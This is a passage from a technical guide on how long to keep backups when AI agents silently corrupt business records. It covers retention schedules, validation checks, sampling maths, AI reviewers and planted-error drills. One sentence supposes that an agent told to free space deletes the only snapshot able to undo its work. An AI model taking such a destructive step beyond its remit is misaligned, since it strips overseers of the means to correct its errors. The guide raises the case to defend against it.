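The last assumption is the least realistic. An agent often starts with a backlog. If it made half of its filing errors in the first ten days and the rest evenly over the next 70, about 64% of the misfiled documents would have no correct version left on day 80. If its daily number of errors instead grew steadily from zero, only about 14% would be lost. An organisation with a log of the agent's writes can count those older than its oldest backup copy instead of relying on these guesses.

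Recoverable records may also have to be restored from different copies. If an employee correctly updated a document on day 50 and the agent misfiled it on day 70, the day-30 copy contains an outdated version, and the right one is in the copy from the morning of day 70. Google makes the same point about low-grade corruption, which requires engineers to restore different parts of the data to different points in time.

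Creeping corruption also makes a long tail worse, because the longest incidents alter the most records. Suppose an organisation keeps 90 days of backups and has many such incidents, each altering records at the same steady rate until someone recognises it. With the long-tailed latencies from the table, only about 11% of the incidents last longer than 90 days, but they run for so long that about 38% of all the altered records have no clean version left.

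## Choosing what to keep and when it may be deleted

A retention policy sets how far back the oldest copy goes, how closely the copies are spaced, and what must happen before the system may delete one. Many organisations choose the spacing first, because they know how much recent work they can tolerate losing, and then keep as many copies as the storage budget allows, so the budget determines how far back the copies go. To protect against silent corruption, they should decide how far back to go first, because even fifty closely spaced copies are of little use if the agent damaged the data before the first was made.

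### Reach first, then spacing

How far back backups must reach depends on how long errors take to detect. An organisation decides what share of errors it can accept having no clean copy for, then picks the matching window. In the earlier examples, a 1% risk required 93 to 459 days. The organisation should choose a window separately for each kind of data. At the kitchen equipment wholesaler, a single short window would not cover the suppliers paid once a year, and a single long one would keep a year of everything just to cover them.

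The retention window must also include time for people to react. If a clerk notices wrong prices on a Friday evening and nobody can act until Monday to stop backups from expiring, a clean copy due to expire on Saturday is lost. Adding a week to the estimate covers most such delays.

Recent copies should be spaced according to how much new data the organisation can accept losing, as Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* also recommends. The time it takes to detect an error doesn't affect this spacing, as Aupy and colleagues proved for simulations that can keep every checkpoint. Keeping old copies close together shortens the gap between the last clean copy and the error, so fewer correct changes are missing from that copy.

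### Thinning to 35 daily, 12 weekly and 12 monthly copies

A thinned schedule might keep 35 daily, 12 weekly and 12 monthly copies. That is at most 59 copies, or fewer if the system lets one copy serve as both a daily and a weekly one.

The schedule is certain to reach back only 11 months, or about 334 days. When the system makes a new monthly copy, it deletes the oldest of the twelve, and the oldest one left is then 11 months old. This is the same *k* − 1 as in the checkpoint formula. Likewise, the daily copies are certain to cover only 34 days and the weekly copies 77.

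Even so, thinning makes far better use of a fixed number of copies than keeping only the most recent ones. The table shows the share of errors that would have no clean copy left under three schedules, for two of the earlier latency distributions.

| Schedule | Certain reach | Long-tailed, median 14 days | Exponential, median 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 daily copies | 34 days | 28% | 68% |
| 59 daily copies | 58 days | 17% | 51% |
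| 35 daily, 12 weekly, 12 monthly | 334 days | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Aupy and colleagues analysed only systems that keep the last *k* checkpoints, but suggest that keeping some older ones instead would lower the risk. The table supports this for business backups.

Applied to the wholesaler's data, the schedule would cover most of the estimated latencies:

| Data | Estimated latency | Copies that reach back far enough | Largest gap between clean copy and error |
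|---|---|---|---|
| Account of a supplier paid weekly | 12 days | Daily | 1 day |
| Sales tables | 41 days | Weekly | 7 days |
| Contract register | 95 days | Monthly | 31 days |
| Customers' tax codes | 112 days | Monthly | 31 days |
| Standby database's settings | 365 days | None for certain | – |
| Account of a supplier paid yearly | 370 days | None for certain | – |

Fourteen monthly copies would cover the last two rows as well, because thirteen intervals always add up to at least 393 days.

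#### The gap before the error

The last column shows the drawback of thinning. Suppose a customer moves house on 10 March and an employee enters the new address. On 28 March an agent overwrites it with someone else's, and nobody notices until September. By then, only monthly copies remain from that period. The 1 March copy has the old address, and the 1 April copy has the agent's mistake. The correct address was in the daily copies from 11 to 28 March, which expired in April and early May.

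How often a clean copy holds an outdated value depends on how quickly the records change. If a random 1% of them change each day, and the agent's errors are also random, then about 14% of the records it corrupts will have had a correct change between the last monthly copy and the error. The share is about 3% with weekly copies and 0.5% with daily ones. Storware suggests keeping quarterly copies as well as monthly ones. Where only the quarterly copies are left, the share would be about a third.

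Agents tend to work on records in active use, so the real shares are probably higher. A log that stores the old value with each change closes the gap because it keeps every intermediate version. A product's own revision history also closes it. Google has found revision history useful after some kinds of corruption, but not after most accidental deletions, because some products remove the history along with the item.

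### What a year of copies takes up

Suppose 1% of a 1 TB (1,000 GB) database, or 10 GB, changes every day. If each backup is a full copy, a year of daily backups takes up 365 TB. The thinned schedule takes up 59 TB, or 84% less.

Most backup systems make one full copy and then store incremental copies, which contain only what has changed since the previous backup. If 10 GB changes each day, a year of daily incremental copies takes 3.65 TB on top of the 1 TB full copy.

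Thinning these to monthly increments saves much less than one might expect. A monthly increment contains every block of data that changed at least once during the month. If the changes are spread evenly at random, the share of blocks that escape change for 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the other 26% have to go into the increment. Twelve of these take

12 × 0.26 TB ≈ 3.1 TB

Thirty daily increments add up to 30% of the database's size, and one monthly increment takes up 26%. The monthly increment is smaller only because it stores just the last version of any block that changed more than once that month.

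The result changes with the pattern of the changes:

| What changes each day | 365 daily increments | 12 monthly increments |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10 GB every day | 3.65 TB | 0.12 TB |
| A random 10 GB | 3.65 TB | About 3.1 TB |
| 10 GB of new data, with nothing overwritten | 3.65 TB | 3.65 TB |

An administrator can tell which row applies by comparing the size of one monthly increment with the total size of the daily increments for the same month. If the two are close, the organisation may as well keep the daily copies for the whole year and avoid the gap before the error.

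Some backup software compares whole files instead of blocks. A file-level increment contains the entire file even if only one block changed, as O'Reilly's *Backup and Recovery Basics* explains. If the 1 TB database is a single file, every file-level increment is in effect a full copy, and thinning saves the full 84%.

Long chains of increments are also risky. Google describes a full backup from three years ago followed by daily increments, where a complete restore must apply more than 1,000 backups in order, any of which may fail. To shorten the chain, an administrator can make a new full copy every quarter. A year of backups then takes 7.65 TB, made up of four full copies and 3.65 TB of increments. The software also has to keep each full copy until the last increment that depends on it expires, so some data stays up to three months longer than the policy specifies.

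#### Is longer retention too expensive?

At an assumed price of €20 per terabyte per month, 365 full copies of a 1 TB database would cost €7,300 a month, which few organisations would pay. One full copy and a year of daily increments would cost €93 a month. Thinning the increments to monthly ones would reduce this to about €82, so the organisation would lose most of its daily versions to save €11 a month.

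A single incident can cost much more. In the case of the misfiled documents, 300 had no correct version left in the backups. If an employee needs 15 minutes to read and refile each one, that is 75 hours of work. Those documents can be refiled because their contents are still readable, but a forecast that a manager typed in last spring can't be recovered once the backups no longer hold a correct version.

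Cost is a much stronger objection for very large datasets. At 500 TB, with the same rate of change, a year of increments and one full copy would cost over €46,000 a month. But agents seldom write to all of a large dataset. An engineer can export the tables and fields that the agent is allowed to change and keep those exports longer than the other backups. The wholesaler's supplier accounts and database settings might come to 50 MB. Exporting them in full every day and keeping the exports for two years takes 36.5 GB, which costs less than a euro a month and doesn't require thinning or a chain of increments.

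### Deleting a copy only after a check

Under an ordinary schedule, the system deletes each copy at a set age, whether or not anyone has looked at the data since. The alternative is to keep each copy at least until someone has verified a later one.

Suppose a company copies its contract register every day, and on the first of each month its legal team compares all of the agent's changes with the signed contracts. On 1 June the team finds no errors, so the copy made right after the check is clean, and the older ones are no longer needed to undo the agent's errors. On 1 July the team is short of staff and postpones the check by a week. With 35-day retention, the system would delete the 1 June copy on about 6 July, and if the agent had gone wrong on 2 June, no clean copy would be left by the check on 8 July. Under the rule, the system keeps the 1 June copy however late the check is. The delay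 takes up some extra storage, 10 GB a day for the database in the example above.

An age limit works only if the organisation has correctly estimated how long errors go undetected. The rule works without that estimate, but it does need a check that finds the errors.

#### The model behind the rule

In the second half of their report, Aupy and colleagues describe the same idea for simulations. The program checks for errors at regular intervals and saves a checkpoint immediately after each check that finds none, before new errors can creep in. The latest checkpoint saved this way is always correct, so the program never has to go back further than that when a later check fails. This removes the risk of an irrecoverable failure, which was one in two over ten days in one of their earlier examples.

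The best ratio of checks to copies depends on how long each takes. If a check is quick, it is worth running several for each copy, because the program then finds an error sooner and repeats less work. If a copy is quick and a check slow, it can be better to make several copies per check. When a copy took 6 seconds and a check 100, the best pattern was one check for every three copies. When a copy took 60 seconds and a check 300, it was one check for every two copies.

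Business records are a much more extreme version of the case where checking takes longer than copying. The system copies a register automatically in minutes, but lawyers need days to compare a month of changes with signed contracts. It therefore makes sense to make many copies for each check. The company in the example would keep the last verified copy and the thirty or so daily copies made since then. The verified copy guarantees that a repair is possible, and the later ones limit how much correct work has to be redone.

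Each check needs to cover only what has changed since the last verified copy, but this works only if every month's changes are eventually checked. If nobody ever checks August's changes, a clean check of September's changes doesn't show that the copy of 1 October is clean.

Data that no longer changes is less of a burden to back up. Google uses "trust points", portions of data that engineers verify once the data is too old to change. The engineers then copy those portions for recovery, and later backups need to include only what is new. For example, a closed accounting year needs only one verified copy, and any later write to it by an agent is a reason to raise an alarm.

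#### Checks that find errors late

The model assumes that a check finds every error as soon as it runs. Benoit and colleagues drop this assumption for the kind of check described earlier, which finds an error only once it has grown. If every error shows within *D* steps, counting the step in which it began, a program that saves a checkpoint every *M* steps has to keep at least

*k* = ⌈(*D* − 1)/*M*⌉ + 1

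of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. When a check finds nothing, every checkpoint from at least *D* − 1 steps ago is certain to be good. The program may then delete what came before the newest of these. If the check fails, the program goes back to the oldest checkpoint it has kept, since the newer ones may contain an error that an earlier check missed.

The wholesaler could apply this to its sales forecasts. Suppose each manager reviews each of their forecasts at least once every 91 days and always notices a figure they didn't enter, even if they no longer remember the right one. Then *D* is 91, and the company needs 90/30 + 1 = 4 monthly copies (*M* = 30), 14 weekly copies, or two copies taken 90 days apart. All three plans guarantee a clean copy, but the company loses fewer correct changes when the copies are closer together.

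In simulations, Benoit and colleagues found that the maximum delay had a large effect on total running time, while the share of errors a check catches at each attempt, from 10% upwards, made no measurable difference. For a company setting retention, a review that reaches every record within a known time is therefore more useful than one that is better at catching errors but skips some records.

#### When the check itself misses errors

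Real managers sometimes miss a wrong figure. If each check catches only a fixed share of the remaining errors, as in the misposted invoice example, some can survive any number of checks. Benoit and colleagues calculate how many attempts it takes to bring the chance of a miss below one in a million. The table also includes a looser target of 1%.

| Chance that one check catches the error | Checks until at most 1% of errors remain | Checks until at most one in a million remains |
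|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 28 |
| 20% | 21 | 62 |

If a monthly check catches 40% of errors, it takes ten months of checks to be 99% sure of catching any given error, so a copy isn't safe to treat as clean until then. A company that deletes its older copies after the first clean result would delete the only clean version of more than half the damaged records.

Repeated checks of business records may do even worse than this, because some errors escape the same check every time. A wrong tax code doesn't grow the way an error in a simulation does, so it can stay in every "verified" copy.

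This makes deletion after a weak check worse than a plain age limit, because it removes old copies earlier and with more confidence. The safer rule is to delete a copy only when it has reached its minimum age and someone has verified a later one, so that the check can lengthen retention but never shorten it. What the check compares also matters. Google Cloud recommends automated consistency checks after each backup, which can show that a copy is complete and readable but don't catch a misfiled contract.

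Benoit and colleagues leave false alarms out of their model, but in a company every false alarm pauses deletion until someone investigates it. If that happens every week, someone will eventually switch off the rule that stops deletion.

### Pinning a snapshot before an agent's run

Few organisations can check a whole database against outside sources, even once a year, but an organisation can check what one agent did in one run, because the run has a beginning and an end and the log lists its changes. A pinned snapshot applies the rule to a single run.

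Suppose an agent is to reclassify 12,000 contracts over a weekend. The person responsible for the run would

1. take a snapshot on Friday evening, after the last employee has stopped work,
2. label it with the number of the run, and write down who may release it and under what condition,
3. let the agent work,
4. compare its changes, or a random sample of them, with the signed contracts, and
5. release the snapshot once the condition is met, so that the system may delete it.

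The snapshot has to be a type that the product doesn't delete automatically. In Amazon RDS, for example, automated backups expire with the retention period, but a manual snapshot stays until someone deletes it. The agent's account should not have permission to delete snapshots, because an agent told to free up space could otherwise delete the only copy that could undo its work.

The condition in step 2 depends on how many changes the team checks. If it checks all 12,000, it can release the snapshot as soon as it has corrected the errors. If it checks a sample of 300 and finds no errors, up to about 120 contracts may still be wrong, so it could keep the snapshot until after the next event that would expose an error, such as the quarterly review of the register.

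A pinned snapshot takes up more space as the live data changes. In the 1 TB database with random changes, it needs about 0.26 TB after a month, 0.6 TB after three months and 0.97 TB after a year. Pinned snapshots taken on successive days share most of their blocks, so 90 daily ones together take only about 0.9 TB. The quota on manual snapshots is likely to run out before the storage does.

An agent that answers customers and updates their records all day has no separate runs. Its operator can treat each day or week as a run and exempt the backup made before it from deletion until someone has checked that period's changes. If the checks fall behind, the number of exempt backups grows, which is a sign that the agent is changing records faster than people can check them.

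Pins help only with errors that the check finds or that surface before the release. For errors that surface later, the organisation still needs its monthly copies.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance covers how often to make backups in much more detail than how long to keep them. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST's catalogue for US federal agencies, leaves each agency to set a backup frequency that fits its objectives for recovery time and loss of recent data. The backup control does not require a retention length. The example schedule in NIST's later draft on storage security reaches back only a month, even though the draft warns of intruders who wait for good backups to expire.

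The principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre include the ability to restore from an earlier version when later ones are corrupt. Backups should meet the same requirement to protect against silent corruption, although the guidance is about attackers.

The Essential Eight is a list of basic security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate, with a scale that shows how thoroughly an organisation has applied them. Earlier versions of the scale required organisations to keep backups for three months or longer at the highest level, and for one to three months at the levels below. A 2021 revision dropped these figures, and organisations now set the retention period according to their business continuity requirements.

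The three-month figure came without reference to how long errors stay hidden. A 90-day window would have been too short for the wholesaler's contract errors, which had an estimated latency of 95 days. In the earlier calculations, it left 11% of errors without a clean copy under the long-tailed distribution, and 35% with a median of 60 days. The current wording at least allows an organisation to reason from its own latency, but does not prompt it to, because a manager planning for business continuity will probably think of fires and failed disks, for which last night's copy is enough.

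Cloud providers give more definite advice, but base it on the database's settings. Google Cloud's *Prevent data loss for your instance by increasing backup retention* describes an automatic adviser that recommends longer retention for any production database that has automated backups but keeps fewer than 21 of them. Twenty-one daily backups always reach back at least 20 days, which is longer than the usual seven-day default but about half of what the wholesaler's sales tables need.

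Google's engineers describe a tiered approach for applications that lack point-in-time recovery. They might take local snapshots several hours apart and keep them for a few days, because these are quick to restore but expensive. Cheaper full and incremental copies, made every two days, can be kept for longer. They put soft deletion in front of both tiers, commonly with a delay of 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, but it doesn't help when an agent has overwritten a value. The engineers don't say how long to keep the copies in the longer tier, so an organisation that copies the design still has to work out that figure, which matters most for silent corruption.

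### Erasing personal data from old copies

The GDPR and its British version limit how long an organisation may keep personal data, however good its backup technology is. They also let people ask for the erasure of their data in many circumstances, and the organisation normally has to answer within a month. If it erases a customer's record in May, the record may still be in twelve monthly backups, and restoring any of them would bring it back.

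The ICO accepts that erased data may remain in backups until the system overwrites them, provided that the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime and tells the person clearly what will happen to it. Data is beyond use when nobody uses it for any other purpose while it waits for deletion.

How long deleted customer data may stay in backups depends on the circumstances, but Google's published policy gives some idea. According to the policy, complete deletion generally takes around two months, which often includes up to a month for recovering data removed by mistake. Under a 2024 version of the policy, data can also remain in Google's encrypted backups for up to six months. One company's practice doesn't establish what the law permits, but an organisation that wants to keep customers' data in backups for twelve months should be able to explain why it needs twice as long.

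Silent corruption can be part of that explanation, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and old copies are one way to correct errors. The argument is much stronger with evidence, because a general wish to be safe justifies very little. For example, a record showing that 5% of an agent's errors surfaced after more than six months justifies keeping copies of the affected fields for longer.

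An organisation can also narrow the conflict:

- It can limit the long-lived copies to the fields that agents write, and leave out the rest of the customer's record.
- It can keep a list of erased record numbers outside the database and delete those records again after every restore.
- It can encrypt each person's data with a separate key. Deleting the key makes that person's data unreadable in every copy at once, including immutable ones that nobody can edit.

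Erasing one person's data this way does not hinder recovery, because nobody will need to repair the record of a customer who has asked the company to delete it. Deleting every backup after a month to satisfy the law, however, would remove the copies needed to correct everyone else's records.

Pinned snapshots are exempt from the schedule, so one could stay for years, with thousands of customers' data in it, if the employee who took it leaves the company. Each pin should have a review date, when somebody either releases it or records why it is still needed.

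### Do old copies lose their value?

Old copies also become steadily less useful, which is another argument against long retention. Google points out that later transactions build on bad data and that data formats change, so restoring from a given backup becomes harder over time. If 1% of the records in a database change at random each day, a year-old copy matches the live database in less than 3% of them and would be a poor replacement for it.

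But to repair silent corruption, an engineer usually opens the old copy next to the live database and looks up what particular records contained before the agent changed them, rather than restoring the whole copy. The copy's usefulness then depends on how long before the error the system made it, not on its age today. If the agent made its mistake a year ago, a copy from the night before still has the right value for nearly every record the agent spoiled, while a copy made a week after the mistake has the wrong one.

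The records whose errors take longest to find are also the ones whose old copies stay accurate. An error can go unnoticed for a year mostly because nobody uses the record, and unused records seldom change. The insurer's account number in last year's copy, for example, is very likely still correct.

Changes in format are a more serious problem. If the company has since split one address field into four, or replaced its accounting software, the old backup may not load into any software it still runs. Exporting the tables as plain text files, with a description of each column, avoids most of this problem because almost any program can read them. Google cautions that converting data can introduce errors, and that a field's meaning may differ between the two formats. An organisation should therefore keep exports alongside its ordinary backups, and open the oldest of each after every major change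 to the database.

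## Finding wrong data sooner

Better checks shorten the detection latency, so an organisation can keep its backups for less time. At the kitchen equipment wholesaler, contract errors go unnoticed for about 95 days because the legal team reviews the register only once a quarter. If the team compared the agent's changes with the signed contracts every week, a month of backups would cover the errors it caught.

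The checks that take the least work test whether data is intact and well formed, so a plausible wrong value passes them. The table lists the common checks, from least to most work, and shows how each would deal with three mistakes by an agent.

| Check | 500 customers deleted | Supplier given another supplier's bank account | Current contract filed as expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
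| Scans in backup products | May catch it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Row counts and schema tests | Catch it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Business rules | Catch it, with a limit on deletions | Catch it, if no two suppliers may share an account | Catch it, if the recorded end date is right |
| Comparison with an outside source | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Comparison of successive backups | Catches it | Lists it among all other changes | Lists it among all other changes |
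| Human review of a sample | Catches it, if the sample includes deletions | Catches it, if the record is in the sample | Catches it, if the record is in the sample |

### Checksums, backup scans and row counts

A checksum, like the hash in an immutable backup, shows only whether data has changed since the system stored it. Spanner, the database behind most of Google's largest products, uses checksums widely. It detects or prevents corruption by faulty hardware several times a week, according to Bacon's *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (2022). Spanner also keeps copies of each database in several data centres and by default compares them once a week. If one copy differs from the rest, an operator destroys the faulty part and the system rebuilds it from the others.

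Checksums and comparisons between data centres don't catch an agent's mistake, because the database computes a correct checksum for the wrong value and copies the value to every data centre.

Many backup products scan each new copy for signs of ransomware. Encrypted files look like random data and hardly compress, so the backup suddenly grows. An unusual number of files also change or disappear. An agent's errors are too small to trigger such an alarm. If an agent overwrites 400 prices in a database where 10 GB changes every day, the backup grows by only about 3 MB, or 0.03% of a normal day's changes, even if each price is in a separate 8 KB block.

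A schema defines a table's columns, data types and links to other tables. Schema tests check, for example, that no required field is empty and that every order belongs to an existing customer, and a row count shows whether records have disappeared. These tests take little compute and catch deletions well. But lost entries made up only about a quarter of the damage that the Claude 4.6 models did in the DELEGATE-52 editing test, so a row count would not have detected the rest.

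### Business rules

European bank account numbers contain two check digits, which expose most typing errors. They don't help when an agent copies another supplier's account number, because the copied digits are correct. A business rule, which describes how an organisation's records should fit together, can cover this case. If the rule is that no two suppliers may share an account, a nightly check would catch the mistake the same night. Some suppliers do share an account, such as two subsidiaries of the same group, so the rule needs a list of exceptions.

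Similarly, a rule could forbid filing a contract as expired while its recorded end date is in the future. But if the agent misread the date and filed the contract accordingly, the two fields agree and the rule doesn't catch the error.

Other rules check that an agent hasn't changed data it should leave alone. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that work on office documents, uses a program that checks both the requested edit and whether protected parts, such as other worksheets, are unchanged. The researchers tested the program by deliberately damaging 36 correct documents in 180 ways, and it detected the damage in 174 cases. Business rules will rarely do as well, because the program's checks were written for each task and some of the damage was obvious, such as missing files. But the idea is easy to copy. If an agent's job is to update prices, any change outside the price column should raise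 an alarm. This rule doesn't require knowing the correct prices, but it won't catch a wrong price within the column.

An alarm on the number of changes catches sudden mass errors. After its music service deleted tracks by mistake, Google recommended one that goes off when total deletions exceed an extreme threshold, such as ten times the level that 95% of past observations stay below. If an agent changes no more than 1,200 records on 95% of days, the alarm would go off above 12,000 changes in a day. It would not catch an agent that misfiles ten documents a day.

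### Out-of-band validation at Google

Google calls its version of these rules out-of-band data validation. A program separate from the application reads the stored data and tests the rules. It therefore also checks data written without going through the application, such as by an agent with direct access to the database.

These validators usually run as batch jobs spread over many machines. Gmail's daily validators use a significant share of the service's computing resources. They also slow Gmail for users, because reading old messages pushes recently used data out of fast memory. Engineers therefore limit the validators' speed, and one redesign cut competition for disk access by 60%.

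When a full check takes more than a day, Google recommends running a less rigorous check every day to catch the most disastrous errors, and a more thorough one less often. It also recommends testing only for errors that would be devastating to users, because engineers stop using a validator that fails whenever someone makes a legitimate change.

Google Drive's validators also repair the mismatches they find between files and folder listings. In 2013 these repairs let engineers wait until the following Monday to fix a fault that could have been an emergency. Automatic repair is riskier for an agent's errors. For example, if a contract is filed as expired but has a future end date, the program can't determine which is wrong.

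Small teams generally lack the resources to build all this, so Google has a central team that maintains the framework, while each product team writes its own rules. Most companies have a much easier task because they have less data. Google calculates that one machine reading 300 MB a second would take eight decades to read 700 petabytes. At that speed, 1 TB takes about an hour. A company with that much data can use a nightly database query to check it against the most important rules. Most of the work is writing the rules and having someone investigate the failures every morning.

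### Comparing data with outside sources and older backups

Reconciliation, which compares a value with a source the agent could not have changed, is the most reliable way to find a wrong value that looks plausible. It can mean checking a supplier's bank account number against its invoices, a contract's end date against the signed document, or the number of ovens in the warehouse against a stocktake.

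A company has to check its data against an independent source. If an agent enters a wrong account number in the supplier table and a nightly job copies the table into a data warehouse, comparing the two tables shows no difference. The same problem arises if the agent misreads an invoice and the company compares the supplier table with the agent's notes from it.

A source also covers only some fields. A bank statement confirms the amount of a payment and who received it, but not which department the company charged. Matching the two sets of records takes work too, because a supplier may appear under a slightly different name in each.

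Comparing successive backups requires no outside source. A program loads two copies and lists every record that differs, even if no log recorded the change. However, the list also includes all the correct changes. In the earlier product table example, it would contain 9,000 changed prices, of which the agent had changed 400. An engineer can shorten the list by removing changes logged as made by employees, or by looking only at data that shouldn't change, such as a closed accounting year.

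Nightly comparison works best for settings, because they seldom change and someone can look at every difference. The wholesaler estimated that a wrong user limit on its standby database would go unnoticed for 365 days. Comparing the exported settings every night would reduce that to a day, and it would also show if an agent had shortened a retention period.

For documents, the program should compare content rather than wording. An agent that rewrites a whole file may reword every line without changing the meaning, and Laban and colleagues found that documents that were still correct scored low on simple measures of textual similarity.

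Comparing backups can also miss an error that someone overwrites before the next copy. Bacon describes this limitation in Spanner's weekly audit. If an agent enters a wrong account number on Tuesday and a clerk corrects it on Thursday, the number is the same in both Sunday backups, although the company may have sent a payment to the wrong firm on Wednesday.

### How many records a reviewer has to check

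A person who compares records with their sources can find almost any kind of error, but only in the records they look at. If a share *q* of the records is wrong and the reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record, the number of random checks needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of records that are wrong. If 0.1% are wrong, that is about 3,000 checks, which take 15 days at 200 a day or 60 days at 50 a day.

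A reviewer who misses half of the errors they look at needs twice as long, because only half of the wrong records count:

| Share of records that are wrong | 200 checks a day | 50 checks a day | 200 a day, half missed | 50 a day, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 6 days | 3 days | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 15 days | 60 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| 0.01% | 150 days | 600 days | 300 days | 1,200 days |

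At two minutes per record, checking 200 records takes nearly seven hours, which is a full-time job, while checking 50 takes less than two hours. A company that keeps backups for 35 days and can spare only two hours for checking would probably find the first error after the clean copy had expired.

Choosing a better sample saves more time than adding reviewers. Suppose a table has 100,000 records, and an agent updates 1,000 of them a day and gets ten wrong. If a reviewer checks 200 random records from the whole table each day, it takes 17 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the reviewer instead picks the 200 at random from that day's updates, which are listed in the log, the chance is about 89% on the first day and 99% by the second.

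The sample should also favour fields that nobody would otherwise check. Suppliers paid every week soon complain about a wrong account number, so a reviewer's time is better spent on suppliers paid once a year and on customer notes.

Sampling often misses isolated errors, as the annual audit of invoices does. A reviewer who checks 200 of the day's 1,000 updates has an 80% chance of missing any particular wrong one.

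### AI models as checkers

An AI model can read every change an agent makes at little cost. Laban and colleagues estimate that GPT 5.4 costs about $4 per 1,000 judgments, which was too expensive for their large experiment but easily affordable for a company whose agent makes 1,000 updates a day.

The team asked GPT 5.4 to compare original documents with edited versions and rate from 0 to 100 how far the meaning had survived, with disappointing results. Across 9,851 documents, the correlation between its ratings and the scores from the team's specialised programs was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents identically. For the roughly 4,600 edited versions whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Simple text comparison reached about 0.40. The model tended to rate damaged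 documents too highly when they looked like the original, as they usually do in silent corruption.

GPT 5.4 had the original for comparison, but a model given only a supplier's record can't determine whether the account number is right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proves more generally that no model of any size can supply information about the right answer that its input lacks. Extra context can provide that information when it exists somewhere, such as on an invoice.

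*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how well models tell faulty items from sound ones with and without the source document. Its metric averages the percentages of faulty and sound items classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. No model scored above 58.7% without the source document, and all scored at least 77.5% with it.

#### Does a second model help?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of program code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%.

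Using a different model as the reviewer may therefore help, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference itself caused the improvement. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so a stronger reviewer may matter as much as a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, and results for business records may differ from those for code and tutorials. The study is a single-author preprint.

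Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be with independent errors. At an error rate of 8%, that means two models were both wrong in about 4.9% of cases, instead of 0.64%. When one model made a mistake, another therefore made it too about 60% of the time.

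The researchers express this as an effective number of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open models were worth about 3.5. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, although the combined group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

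*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that large language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different, cheaper kind of judging model. The experiments involved rating texts, so the figures may differ for business records. But if three models approve a change, a company shouldn't treat their approvals as independent or delete old backups because of them.

An AI checker is more useful for deciding which changes a person should look at first. The checker should have the source document, and the reviewer should also sample the changes it approved, because any errors it missed will be among them. The company also has to record failed checks as failures. In Song's experiment, 14 review sessions crashed or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring counted them as reviews that had found nothing. In a nightly check of business records, the same mistake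 would make unchecked changes look correct.

### Holding an agent's changes for approval

An organisation can also hold an agent's changes in a buffer until someone approves them, so a wrong value that the reviewer rejects never reaches the live data.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose employees upload a form after each job. An agent decides whether to update an existing record or add a new one, and a wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect people's pay. CJ Combs, the consultant who helped set up the system, added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store. The system notifies an employee, who can undo a change if the second agent finds duplicates or signs of overwriting.

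The article gives no figures on how well this works. The second agent looks for duplicates and overwriting, so it could miss a new record with the wrong number of hours. It may also miss the same mistakes the first agent misses.

The most serious objection to buffers is the volume of changes to review. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day and each takes a minute to check, approval takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. Reviewers with that workload soon approve changes without reading them, so the approval record is little evidence that anyone checked the changes.

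Buffers also delay correct changes. If a customer's new address waits until Monday for approval, Saturday's delivery goes to the old one. An employee may also update the record while the agent's version is waiting, and approving that version would then overwrite newer data. The software should check that the record hasn't changed since the agent read it.

A buffer suits changes that are rare and would do serious damage if wrong, such as new bank details, deletions, retention settings and bulk updates. Reviewers can check the rest by sampling after the agent has made them.

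Asking for confirmation works well when the person already knows the answer. Combs gave a scheduling agent a step that shows the user the proposed meeting and asks them to confirm it. A salesperson knows which client they meant to meet, but a clerk approving a tax code would need to look up the correct one.

Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical writes to an ordinary script. The script follows fixed steps, records who changed what and when, and saves an "undo file" with the original state. This file preserves the old value for as long as the company keeps it, even after the backups have expired, but it doesn't show whether the new value is wrong.

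### Timing discovery with planted errors

An organisation can measure its detection latency directly by planting harmless errors and waiting for people to find them. Because it knows when each error began, the result doesn't suffer from the bias in records of past incidents, which leave out everything still hidden. A drill could go as follows:

1. Choose about 40 errors of the kinds that the agent has made before, spread over the fields it can write.
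2. Use fields that trigger no payments, deliveries or legal notices, such as a contract's category or an item's description, and leave real customers' personal data alone.
3. Write down each record's correct value, the planted value and the date, and give the list to someone who doesn't review data.
4. Make the changes through the agent's account, so that they look like its other work in the log.
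5. For every error that someone reports, note the date and what led to its discovery.
6. After 90 days, restore the correct values and count the errors that nobody found.

Suppose people find 20 of the 40 errors within 25 days and 31 within 90 days. The other nine are still hidden after 90 days, so keeping backups for only 90 days would have lost the clean copy for 22.5% of the errors. With only 40 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%, which is still much more informative than a guess.

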